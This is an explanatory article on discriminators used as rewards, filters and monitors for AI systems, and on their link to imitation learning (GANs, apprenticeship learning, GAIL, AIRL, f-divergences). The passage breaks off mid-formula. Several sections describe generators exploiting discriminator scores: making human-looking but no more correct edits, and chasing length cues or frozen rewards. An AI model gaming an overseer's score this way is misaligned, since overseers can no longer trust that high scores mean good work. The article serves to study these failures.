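# Learned discriminators as overseers of AI behaviour, and how they relate to imitation learning

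## What generators, discriminators and imitation learning are

In machine learning, a discriminator is a model that learns to tell two kinds of output apart, such as a person's writing from a machine's, or safe text from unsafe text. It takes an output and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. Developers use these scores to oversee AI systems, which produce far more text and code than people can read. Discriminators that compare an AI's work with an expert's are also closely related to imitation learning, in which a system learns a skill by copying someone who already has it. Researchers disagree about how close this relationship is, and about whether copying well makes a system safe.

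*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from bug fixing. The team collected 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with a human-written fix. A language model reads a faulty program and writes a corrected version. A second model, which starts as a copy of the first with a classification layer on top, reads the problem, the faulty program and a candidate fix, and returns the probability that a human wrote the fix. It learns this from both the human fixes and the AI's. The first model then trains to write fixes that score higher, while the second keeps retraining on those newer fixes. In the main version of the method, a fix must also pass the program's tests to receive any reward.

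### Generators, demonstrations and two ways to train

The model that writes the fixes is the generator. Researchers from robotics and game playing call it the policy, a rule that gives every possible action a probability in every situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action, which adds that token to the text. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer. So for any prompt a generator has a probability distribution over answers, which one can compare with an expert's.

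In imitation learning, the human supplies demonstrations, which are recorded outputs or actions of a trusted expert. In robotics, a person often produces them by steering the robot with a joystick. Santana (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that the expert can also be a scripted controller or an already trained policy. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. They add that imitation does not generally aim to outperform the expert, although a few methods try to correct for the expert's mistakes.

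The plainest form of imitation is behavioural cloning, which people who work on language models usually call supervised fine-tuning. Training raises the probability that the generator gives to each demonstrated output. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $\pi_\theta$ for a generator with adjustable weights $\theta$. The objective is then

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

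the average log-probability of the expert's answers. There is no discriminator in it, and the generator writes nothing of its own while it learns.

Cloning does, however, shrink a particular measure of distance between the expert and the model. Take one prompt with only three possible answers, a, b and c. The expert gives them with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the model with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is

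$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{expert}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}) = \sum_x p_{\text{expert}}(x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{expert}}(x)}{p_{\text{model}}(x)}.$$

The divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the expert, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the expert divided by its probability under the model. Santana describes it as the information lost when the second distribution (here the model's) is used in place of the first (the expert's). In this example only answer a contributes, because b is equally probable under both and the expert never gives c. The divergence is therefore $0.7 \ln(0.7/0.5) \approx 0.236$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

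A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal (*Some Theoretical Properties of GANs*, 2018). Swapping the two distributions can change its value greatly. If the model comes first in the formula, the divergence is infinite, because the model gives answer c a probability of 0.2 and the other distribution gives it zero.

Splitting the logarithm turns the formula into $\sum p_{\text{expert}} \log p_{\text{expert}} - \sum p_{\text{expert}} \log p_{\text{model}}$, which shows the link to cloning. The first sum depends only on the expert. Cloning maximises the second sum, which is subtracted, so it minimises the KL divergence with the expert as the first argument. In the example, the model's average log-probability on the expert's answers is −0.846, the best any model could reach is −0.611, and the gap is the same 0.236.

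Reinforcement learning works on the generator's own outputs instead. The generator writes an answer, some procedure attaches a number to it (the reward), and training makes answers with high rewards more probable and answers with low rewards less so. In the bug-fixing case part of the reward comes from a verifier, a fixed program that runs the tests and returns 1 or 0. Most of what people want from a language model has no such program. Sun and van der Schaar put the lack of a reward signal first among the obstacles to wider use of reinforcement learning on language models, and a learned discriminator is one way to supply the signal. A common form of the objective is

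$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, often the generator as it stood before this training, and $\beta$ sets how firmly the KL term holds the generator near that reference.

### What the discriminator separates, and what its score is for

The word "discriminator" covers models with quite different jobs, so it helps to ask separately which two classes a model learned to tell apart and how people use its score.

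The bug-fixing discriminator is an origin discriminator, which separates the expert's outputs from the generator's. The developers need only the demonstrations to label its training data, since they already know where each output came from. A quality discriminator needs someone to judge which outputs are better. The usual example is the reward model, which usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. A harm classifier separates permitted from forbidden content, so someone must first decide what to forbid.

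As for the uses, a score that serves as a training reward changes the generator's weights. An output filter leaves the weights alone and controls which outputs get through. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes many present guardrails in these terms: a classifier scores a finished response, and the system then blocks or rewrites it. A filter can also select. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained origin discriminators on eight measured features of an answer, among them its length, its topics and its helpfulness, and returned the highest-scoring of 16 candidates. In other runs they used the same kind of score as a training reward. (Their expert was itself an AI, GPT-5.1.)

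A monitor only scores and reports, and a person or another program decides what happens next. A filter also acts on the score. The safety filter in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), for example, combines a monitor that evaluates each proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies a safe alternative, and a rule for switching to the alternative when the monitor's score drops too low.

| The discriminator separates | Score as training reward | Score as output filter | Score as monitor |
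|---|---|---|---|
| Expert from AI | Damani and colleagues reward bug fixes that resemble human ones | Wiliński and colleagues return the most expert-like of 16 candidates | An alarm goes off when an action looks unlike the demonstrations |
| Better from worse | A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning | The system discards low-scoring answers | Low-scoring work goes to a human reviewer |
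| Permitted from forbidden | Forbidden content lowers the reward | The system blocks or rewrites the response | A log records suspect outputs for later investigation |

Discriminators in the reward column also differ in whether they keep learning. Damani and colleagues co-train theirs with the generator, whereas developers train the standard reward model once and freeze its weights before reinforcement learning starts. The reason to co-train an origin discriminator, according to Wiliński and colleagues, is that one fitted only to the generator's early outputs can keep rewarding cues that no longer distinguish the generator's current outputs from the expert's.

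### The generative adversarial network and its optimal discriminator

Co-training of this sort is older than today's language models. In 2014 Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks together, a generator that produces samples and a discriminator that estimates the probability that a sample came from the training data rather than from the generator. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, each of whom has to improve because the other does. The design became known as the generative adversarial network, or GAN. Both networks train on one quantity and push it in opposite directions:

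$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{expert}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{model}}}\big[\log(1 - D(x))\big].$$

Here $p_{\text{expert}}$ is the distribution of the training data, which in imitation learning consists of the expert's outputs. $V$ is high when $D$ scores the expert's outputs near 1 and the model's outputs near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it.

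What would a perfect discriminator return? Hold the generator fixed and write $V$ as a sum over outputs:

$$V = \sum_x \Big[p_{\text{expert}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{model}}(x)\log(1-D(x))\Big].$$

If $D$ may take any value at each output, one can maximise each term on its own. The derivative of a term with respect to $D(x)$ is $p_{\text{expert}}(x)/D(x) - p_{\text{model}}(x)/(1-D(x))$. Setting this to zero and solving for $D(x)$ gives

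$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{expert}}(x)}{p_{\text{expert}}(x) + p_{\text{model}}(x)}.$$

The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. If a fair coin flip decides whether the expert or the model answers, and we see only the answer $x$, then $D^*(x)$ is the probability that it came from the expert. Rearranging gives the density ratio, $D^*/(1-D^*) = p_{\text{expert}}/p_{\text{model}}$, which is how many times more probable the answer is under the expert than under the model. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) treats the optimal discriminator as a local density ratio, with one value for each point. A real discriminator only approximates the optimal one, because it is a network of limited size trained on a finite number of samples.

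For the three answers from before, the values are these:

| Answer | Expert | Model | Density ratio | $D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.583 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The expert gives answer a 70% of the time, but a scores only 0.583 because the model often gives it too. If the model gave a only 10% of the time, a would score 0.875. The score compares how likely an output is to come from the expert and from the model, so it changes whenever the generator changes. On an even mix of expert and model answers, even the best possible discriminator would name the right source only 60% of the time, because b is no evidence of either source and a is only weak evidence of the expert.

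Substituting $D^*$ back into $V$ yields another measure of distance, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with their shared midpoint $m = (p_{\text{expert}} + p_{\text{model}})/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{expert}}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,m).$$

In the example, the midpoint distribution is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the two KL terms are about 0.108 and 0.047, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.078 nats. The divergence stays the same if expert and model are swapped, and it is finite (at most $\log 2$, about 0.693) even though the expert never gives answer c. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that against the optimal discriminator $V = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JS}$, which is −1.231 here. A generator that lowers $V$ therefore moves its distribution towards the expert's, and $V$ is lowest when the two distributions are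 the same and $D^*$ is 0.5 for every output. Adversarial imitation builds on this result by rewarding a policy for outputs that an origin discriminator scores as the expert's.

The same result points to a practical problem, because a discriminator that returns 0.5 for everything gives the generator no signal to learn from. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) encountered this problem in *Escaping the Verifier* when they trained a language model as a critic to label each answer "expert" or "policy". As the policy came closer to the expert, the critic's labels became closer to random guesses and training became unstable. They switched to a critic that compares an expert answer with a policy answer to the same question and can declare a tie.

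### What a high score means

The formula for $D^*$ depends only on two probabilities, so a high score from an origin discriminator means that an output is more typical of the expert than of the current generator. The score does not directly measure whether the output is good or safe. Suppose answer a is a program with a security hole that the expert tends to overlook, b is a sound program, and c is a better solution that the expert never thought of. The scores would still be 0.583, 0.5 and 0, and a generator trained on them would learn to prefer the program with the security hole.

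Work that resembles an expert's is often good, because people choose experts who do good work. But a discriminator's score reflects quality only if the discriminator can detect what makes the work good. When Damani and colleagues removed the tests from the reward, leaving only the discriminator's score, the generator learned to make small, human-looking edits, but its fixes were correct no more often than before. They reason that the demonstrations show the size of an edit directly but its correctness only implicitly. If the discriminator had learned to recognise correctness, its score would have worked as a verifier.

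Wiliński and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, though less firmly. On held-out data, a randomly chosen expert answer outscored a randomly chosen AI answer about 83% of the time for answers aimed at adults and 91% for answers aimed at children. Yet when the same discriminators picked the best of 16 candidates, the pick beat a random other candidate in only 58% of the comparisons that had a winner. For answers aimed at adults, the figure was 54%, which could be due to chance. Part of the gap may arise because the candidates were very similar. Ranking one model's answers to the same prompt is also harder than telling two models apart.

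A discriminator can also learn to rely on a difference that nobody cares about. In another experiment, Damani and colleagues trained one on the full text of human and AI stories. It relied heavily on length, so the generator's stories swung between longer and shorter during training. Training was steadier when the discriminator was given only short descriptions of plot, style and tone. So "looks like the expert's" means similar in the ways that the discriminator can detect and has learned to use.

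For the same reason, a discriminator that can no longer tell the two sources apart is weak evidence of success. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks both the discriminator's accuracy and the share of exam questions the generator answers correctly on its first attempt. It counts a fall in the discriminator's accuracy towards 50% as progress only if the share of correct answers also rises. Sometimes the learned reward rose but the answers did not improve, and this happened more often when the discriminator scored individual tokens instead of whole answers.

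Cai and colleagues got better results on correctness. Their policy, trained without a verifier, beat the best of the other verifier-free methods by 13.7 percentage points on a puzzle where the goal is to combine four numbers to make 24. Their critic writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and on this puzzle checking the arithmetic takes far less work than finding the combination.

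## When training against a discriminator is imitation learning

A GAN learns to copy single outputs, but most work takes many steps, and each action changes the situation for the next one. In 2004, ten years before the GAN, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed a method for this kind of work, which trains a learner against a classifier that looks for differences between the learner's behaviour and an expert's. They called it apprenticeship learning.

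### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert acts on a reward that nobody has written down, but that this reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, the features might include speed, distance to other cars and collisions. Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the features of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. A policy's feature expectations are the average total of each feature over a run,

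$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. With weights $w$, the policy's expected total reward is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are.

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) and *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) both set out the original algorithm:

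1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations $\mu_E$ by averaging over the recorded runs, and start a list of policies with a random one.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, that give the expert the largest possible lead over the best-scoring policy on the list. This lead is the margin, $\min_i w\cdot(\mu_E - \mu(\pi_i))$.
3. Stop if the margin is at most a small tolerance $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise train a new policy by reinforcement learning with $w\cdot\phi$ as the reward, add it to the list and return to step 2.

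Step 2 fits a linear classifier that separates the expert from every policy found so far, and step 4 looks for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert.

Treat the three answers from before as a one-step task, with three features that record which answer was given. The expert's feature expectations are then its probabilities, 0.7 for a, 0.3 for b and 0 for c. Suppose the first policy always gives c. The weights that best separate it from the expert are proportional to 0.7, 0.3 and −1, so reinforcement learning produces a second policy that always gives a. The weights that best separate the expert from both policies are proportional to −1, 2 and −1, so the third policy always gives b. The margin, which was 1.26 with one policy and 0.37 with two, is now zero. Following "always a" 70% of the time and "always b" 30% of the time matches the expert exactly, although none of the three policies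 resembles the expert on its own.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) also points out that the result is, in general, a mixture of policies. The number of rounds stays manageable. For a simpler variant of the algorithm, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) gives a bound on the number of rounds proportional to $k/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$, where $k$ is the number of features.

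The guarantee takes one line. If $\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|\le\epsilon$, then for every $w$ of length at most 1,

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\| \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

The developer doesn't need to find the true reward, because the policy does about as well as the expert on every candidate reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents this as the way around a basic difficulty in inferring a reward from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning), which is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well.

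### Christiano's correspondence

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had separately proposed training an AI to mimic a human well enough to fool an evaluator. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital, he compared this scheme with Abbeel and Ng's and found that the two match almost perfectly. The post calls the human expert Hugh, the learning system Arthur and the evaluator Eva. Eva corresponds to the classifier in step 2, and Arthur to the reinforcement learner in step 4. Abbeel and Ng call the classifier a reward function, but they warn that it may not be the reward people really want.

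Christiano concludes that the method can never do better than the expert and that it reproduces every quirk of the expert that a linear classifier can measure. Both follow from the inequality above, which limits the difference in either direction. If the expert brakes too often and braking is a feature, a policy that brakes less is as easy to detect as one that brakes more.

The expert's performance is a ceiling only if the classifier can penalise differences from the expert in either direction. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire's variant of apprenticeship learning treats each feature as a quantity to minimise and allows only positive weights. The classifier then can't penalise a policy that scores lower than the expert on every feature, so the policy can end up better than the expert. Because the classifier penalises only being worse, the method is no longer strictly imitation.

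Christiano also explains why Eva has to consider all of Arthur's earlier strategies. In the three-answer task, a classifier trained only on "always a" rewards b, and one trained only on "always b" rewards a, so Arthur could alternate between a and b forever. Arthur and Eva are playing a zero-sum game, in which responding only to the opponent's latest strategy is a poor strategy.

Abbeel and Ng further assume that the reinforcement learner can optimise any linear reward as well as the human can. Christiano's example of what happens otherwise is a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the AI cannot learn to. The classifier may settle on "collects a star, so human", and the AI then chases stars and scores few points, although it could have matched the human's score. (Christiano's remedy is to have the human "meet halfway" by giving up the stars.)

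### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Linear classifiers miss whatever the features leave out. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced them with a neural network, and their derivation shows what training against such a network amounts to. They start from a policy's occupancy measure,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

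which is the discounted number of times that the policy reaches situation $s$ and takes action $a$. Divided by its total, it is a probability distribution over situation-action pairs. Each policy has exactly one occupancy measure and each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so matching the expert's occupancy measure means matching the expert's policy. For a language model, this is the same as matching the distribution over complete answers.

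Now consider the problem of finding the most random policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's, $\rho_E$. There is one constraint for each situation-action pair. The standard method for constrained problems attaches a price $c(s,a)$ to each constraint and works with

$$L(\rho,c) = -H(\rho) + \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\big(\rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. The sum is the policy's expected cost minus the expert's, if $c$ is a cost (a negative reward). Minimising $L$ over $\rho$ with the prices fixed is therefore reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness. Choosing the prices to make that minimum as large as possible is inverse reinforcement learning, because it looks for costs under which the expert does better than any alternative. The problem is convex, so the two steps together solve the original constrained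 problem, and the answer is $\rho_E$. In other words, inferring the expert's reward and then optimising it is a roundabout way of matching the expert's occupancy measure.

Exact matching is useless in practice. A finite set of demonstrations leaves out most situations, and a policy that matched it exactly would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon therefore add a penalty $\psi(c)$ on the costs, and they prove that the policy which results from both steps minimises

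$$-H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E), \qquad \psi^*(x) = \max_c \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) - \psi(c).$$

The penalty on cost functions thus becomes a measure of how far the policy is from the expert. If $\psi$ allows only cost functions that are weighted sums of given features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, then $\psi^*$ is the distance between the policy's and the expert's feature expectations, and the method is Abbeel and Ng's with an entropy bonus.

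Ho and Ermon's own penalty allows any negative cost and is the expert's average of $g(c) = -c - \log(1-e^c)$. To see what it does, write the cost as $c = \log(1-D)$ for some $D$ between 0 and 1. Then $g(c) = -\log(1-D) - \log D$, and substituting gives

$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E) = \max_D \sum_{s,a}\Big[(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)\log(1-D) + \rho_E\log(1-D) + \rho_E\log D\Big].$$

The two terms with $\rho_E\log(1-D)$ cancel, which leaves

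$$\max_D \sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_E\log D + \rho_\pi\log(1-D)\Big].$$

This is the GAN objective $V$, with $D$ as an origin discriminator on situation-action pairs. Goodfellow and colleagues' result therefore applies, and the policy minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert, up to a constant and a scale factor. (Ho and Ermon write $D$ for the probability that the policy, not the expert, produced the pair, so their formulas swap $D$ and $1-D$.) *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still starts from this equivalence, for imitation among several agents.

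The algorithm, known as GAIL, repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the situations it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, so that its score rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the policy's.
3. Give each of the policy's pairs the reward $-\log(1-D)$, and estimate for each action the total reward that follows it.
4. Take a reinforcement learning step on the policy, with a limit on how far the policy may move.

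Because step 3 adds up later rewards, the policy learns both to copy the expert's choices within a situation and to choose actions that lead to situations typical of the expert. The open-source library `imitation` fills every discriminator batch with equal numbers of expert and policy samples. By default, the policy samples come only from the latest round, so unlike Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the library does not compare the expert with every earlier policy.

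Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. With a simulated humanoid, it equalled the expert at every dataset size, whereas behavioural cloning never passed 60%. When the task was to move a robot arm to a target, however, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. Feature-based apprenticeship learning did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot, which illustrates how much poor features can hurt performance. GAIL's drawback was the number of trial runs it needed, about as many as it took to train the expert on the true reward.

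### A discriminator that contains a reward

At equilibrium GAIL's discriminator returns 0.5 for everything, and developers discard it and keep the policy. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed how to get a lasting reward out of the same training. (Abbeel is another of the authors.) They build the generator's own probability $q(x)$ into the discriminator and let it learn only the rest:

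$$D(x) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{Z}e^{R(x)}}{\tfrac{1}{Z}e^{R(x)} + q(x)}.$$

Here $x$ is a whole run or answer, $R$ is a learned network and $Z$ is a learned constant. A language model can supply $q(x)$ directly.

This has the form of the optimal discriminator from before, with $e^{R}/Z$ in place of the expert's probability. The discriminator is optimal when $e^{R(x)}/Z = p_{\text{expert}}(x)$, which does not depend on the generator. In the three-answer example, $R(a)-R(b)$ should be $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$ at every stage of training, while an ordinary discriminator's scores shift as the generator improves.

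Finn and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the expert produces a run with probability proportional to $e^{R}$. The value of $Z$ that minimises the discriminator's loss estimates, from samples, the constant that makes those probabilities sum to 1. With $Z$ at that value, adjusting $R$ to lower the discriminator's loss is the same as adjusting it to make the demonstrations more probable. The generator's loss is the average of $\log(1-D)-\log D$ over its outputs. Substituting the formula for $D$ gives the average of $\log q - R + \log Z$, so minimising the loss maximises the generator's average reward plus its entropy.

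If $R$ can be any function of the whole answer, the recovered reward is the logarithm of how often the expert gives that answer, plus a constant. The insecure program a would therefore still score above the sound program b. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn why an expert acts in a certain way, but without restrictions on $R$ the method recovers only how often the expert gives each answer. Restricting $R$, for example to scoring single steps, can yield more. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), whose discriminator judges one action at a time. It learns how much better an action is than the expert's average choice in that situation, which can then be used to extract a reward.

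### How the reward formula selects the divergence

GAIL pays the generator $-\log(1-D)$, and Finn and colleagues pay it $\log D - \log(1-D)$. Against an optimal discriminator, both are functions of the log density ratio $\ell = \log(p_{\text{expert}}/p_{\text{model}})$. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, showed that the choice of function determines which divergence from the expert the generator minimises. They work with the family of $f$-divergences,

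$$D_f(p_{\text{expert}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}) = \sum_x p_{\text{model}}(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{expert}}(x)}{p_{\text{model}}(x)}\right),$$

which gives a different measure of distance for each convex function $f$ and includes both KL divergences and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, list the common rewards. The last three columns apply them to the three answers.

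| Reward | In terms of $\ell$ | Divergence | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ (AIRL) | $\ell$ | KL with the model first | 0.34 | 0 | $-\infty$ |
| $-\log(1-D)$ (GAIL) | $\log(1+e^{\ell})$ | Jensen-Shannon | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0 |
| $\log D$ (a common variant of GAIL) | $-\log(1+e^{-\ell})$ | An $f$-divergence without a name | −0.54 | −0.69 | $-\infty$ |
| FAIRL | $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | KL with the expert first | −0.47 | 0 | 0 |

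The choice of divergence matters only when the generator cannot match the expert exactly, because all these divergences are zero only at an exact match. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and the policy can represent only one cluster of paths. Minimising the KL divergence with the expert first, as cloning does, spreads the policy over both routes and gives some probability to paths that hit the obstacle. Minimising it with the model first concentrates the policy on one side. Finn and colleagues make this argument for adversarial training in general, since their generator minimises the KL divergence with the model first. But *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) shows that GAIL, which uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, often blends distinct behaviours just as cloning does, and recommends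 that KL divergence instead.

The FAIRL row (Ghasemipour and colleagues' own method) is odd because the lowest reward goes to a, the answer the model should give more often. The average of this reward equals minus the KL divergence, but reinforcement learning treats rewards as fixed while it adjusts the policy, so a small step on these three rewards moves weight from a to b and c, which increases the divergence. Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed the reward's unusual shape and suggested that the policy covers the expert's behaviour from the outside inwards. FAIRL performed well in their experiments but poorly in those of Chirra and colleagues, who blame its steep, unbounded penalties.

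Chirra and colleagues then had a language model propose reward formulas instead of deriving them from theory, and kept those that left the trained policy closest to the expert. The best of 200 candidates was an S-shaped function of $\ell$ between 0 and 1. On the game used for the search, it brought the policy 20% closer to the expert than GAIL did, and it beat the older formulas on most measures in other environments. It doesn't correspond to a valid $f$-divergence, so there is no proof that training with it converges to the expert.

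### The conditions, and what happens without them

Ghasemipour and colleagues' convergence proof, which follows Goodfellow and colleagues', requires the discriminator to reach its optimum in every round. Together with the derivations above, this gives five conditions for training against a discriminator to be imitation learning: the labels record who produced each output, the discriminator is optimal, it keeps retraining on the generator's new outputs, training continues to equilibrium, and the generator is able to produce what the expert produces.

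If the labels record quality instead of origin, judges who prefer c, the better solution that the expert never thought of, would move the generator towards c and away from the expert. With origin labels, a suboptimal discriminator still leaves differences between the generator and the expert. If it can recognise c but cannot tell a from b, it stops detecting a difference once the generator stops giving c, even if the generator then gives b every time.

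The most common departure is to freeze the discriminator. Take the perfect discriminator for the original model, with its scores of 0.583, 0.5 and 0, and train the model to maximise its average score:

$$0.583\,\pi(a) + 0.5\,\pi(b) + 0\cdot\pi(c).$$

At the maximum, the model always gives a. It has stopped giving c, but also b, which accounts for 30% of the expert's answers. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert has risen from 0.078 nats before training to 0.117, so optimising against a perfect but frozen discriminator has made the model imitate the expert less closely. Retraining the discriminator would correct this at once, because the optimal scores against a model that always gives a are 0.41 for a and 1 for b.

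Freezing is not fatal if something else holds the generator back. Let the frozen reward be the log density ratio, and subtract a KL penalty towards the original model with $\beta = 1$, as in the objective for reinforcement learning given earlier. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{expert}}}{p_{\text{model}}}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}) = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{expert}}),$$

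which is largest when $\pi$ equals the expert's distribution. The generator imitates perfectly, with no retraining at all. This depends on the exact strength of the penalty, however. With $\beta = 0.5$ the model gives a 77% of the time, which is more than the expert does, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the model again gives nothing but a.

An output filter can use the same ratio to imitate the expert without changing the model's weights. Multiplying each of the model's probabilities by $D/(1-D)$ gives the expert's probabilities: $0.5\times1.4 = 0.7$, $0.3\times1 = 0.3$ and $0.2\times0 = 0$. To sample from these, the filter would release every a, release b with probability $1/1.4$ (about 71%) and block every c, drawing again whenever it blocks. Best-of-16 selection instead returns a in more than 99.99% of cases, because it always picks the highest-scoring sample.

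| Use of the same perfect discriminator | a | b | c | Divergence from expert (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.078 |
| Frozen reward, no KL penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.117 |
| Frozen log-ratio reward, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Frozen log-ratio reward, $\beta = 1$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 16 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.117 |
| Release in proportion to $D/(1-D)$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

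Exact filtering cannot supply an answer that the model never gives, and the average number of draws it needs per released answer grows with the largest density ratio. Here that number is 1.4. If each of 100 tokens could independently have a ratio as high as 1.4, the filter would need about $1.4^{100}$ draws, roughly 400 trillion. Retraining the generator is therefore the practical option for long outputs.

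### Compounding errors

Behavioural cloning also aims to match the expert's distribution, and it needs no discriminator. The usual argument for adversarial training is that cloning's mistakes can compound over long tasks. Cloning trains the policy only on situations the expert reached, so one mistake can take the policy into a situation the demonstrations do not cover, where further mistakes are more likely.

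Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that, for a given error rate per step, cloning's loss grows in the worst case with the square of the task's length $T$. Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability 0.001 per step and earns nothing from its first error onwards. It loses about 5 steps' worth of reward over a run of 100 steps and about 19 over a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If it could recover after each bad step, it would lose only 0.1 and 0.2 steps' worth.

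One way to avoid this is DAgger, an algorithm in which the expert gives the right action for situations that the policy itself reaches. Its loss grows only linearly with $T$ when mistakes are recoverable. Adversarial imitation also trains on the policy's own situations, but needs no further input from the expert. Suppose the policy's average distribution over situation-action pairs is within a total variation distance $d$ of the expert's, meaning that the probabilities the two give to any set of pairs differ by at most $d$. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the total reward differs by at most $Td$, which is also linear in $T$.

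Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether this explains GAIL's and AIRL's advantage over cloning. FAIRL minimises KL divergence in the same direction as cloning but also matches the situations the policy reaches, so a difference between their scores should come from matching those situations. With four demonstrations on a simulated running robot, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924. With 32 demonstrations, cloning scored 872, whereas DAgger scored 8,418. The experimenters put cloning at a disadvantage by keeping only one step in twenty from each demonstration, but the gap is large on all four robots they tried.

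Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the theoretical case against cloning is weaker than researchers had thought. The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given, whatever the length of the task. But a longer demonstration also contains more data. Foster and colleagues analyse cloning with the log-probability objective, the one used for language models, and count whole runs that contain any disagreement with the expert. Until the first disagreement, the policy and the expert are in the same situations, so this count is the same whether one follows the expert's runs or the policy's. That removes the step in the older argument where errors multiply. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

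$$\text{expert's reward} - \text{policy's reward} \;\le\; 8R_{\max}\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

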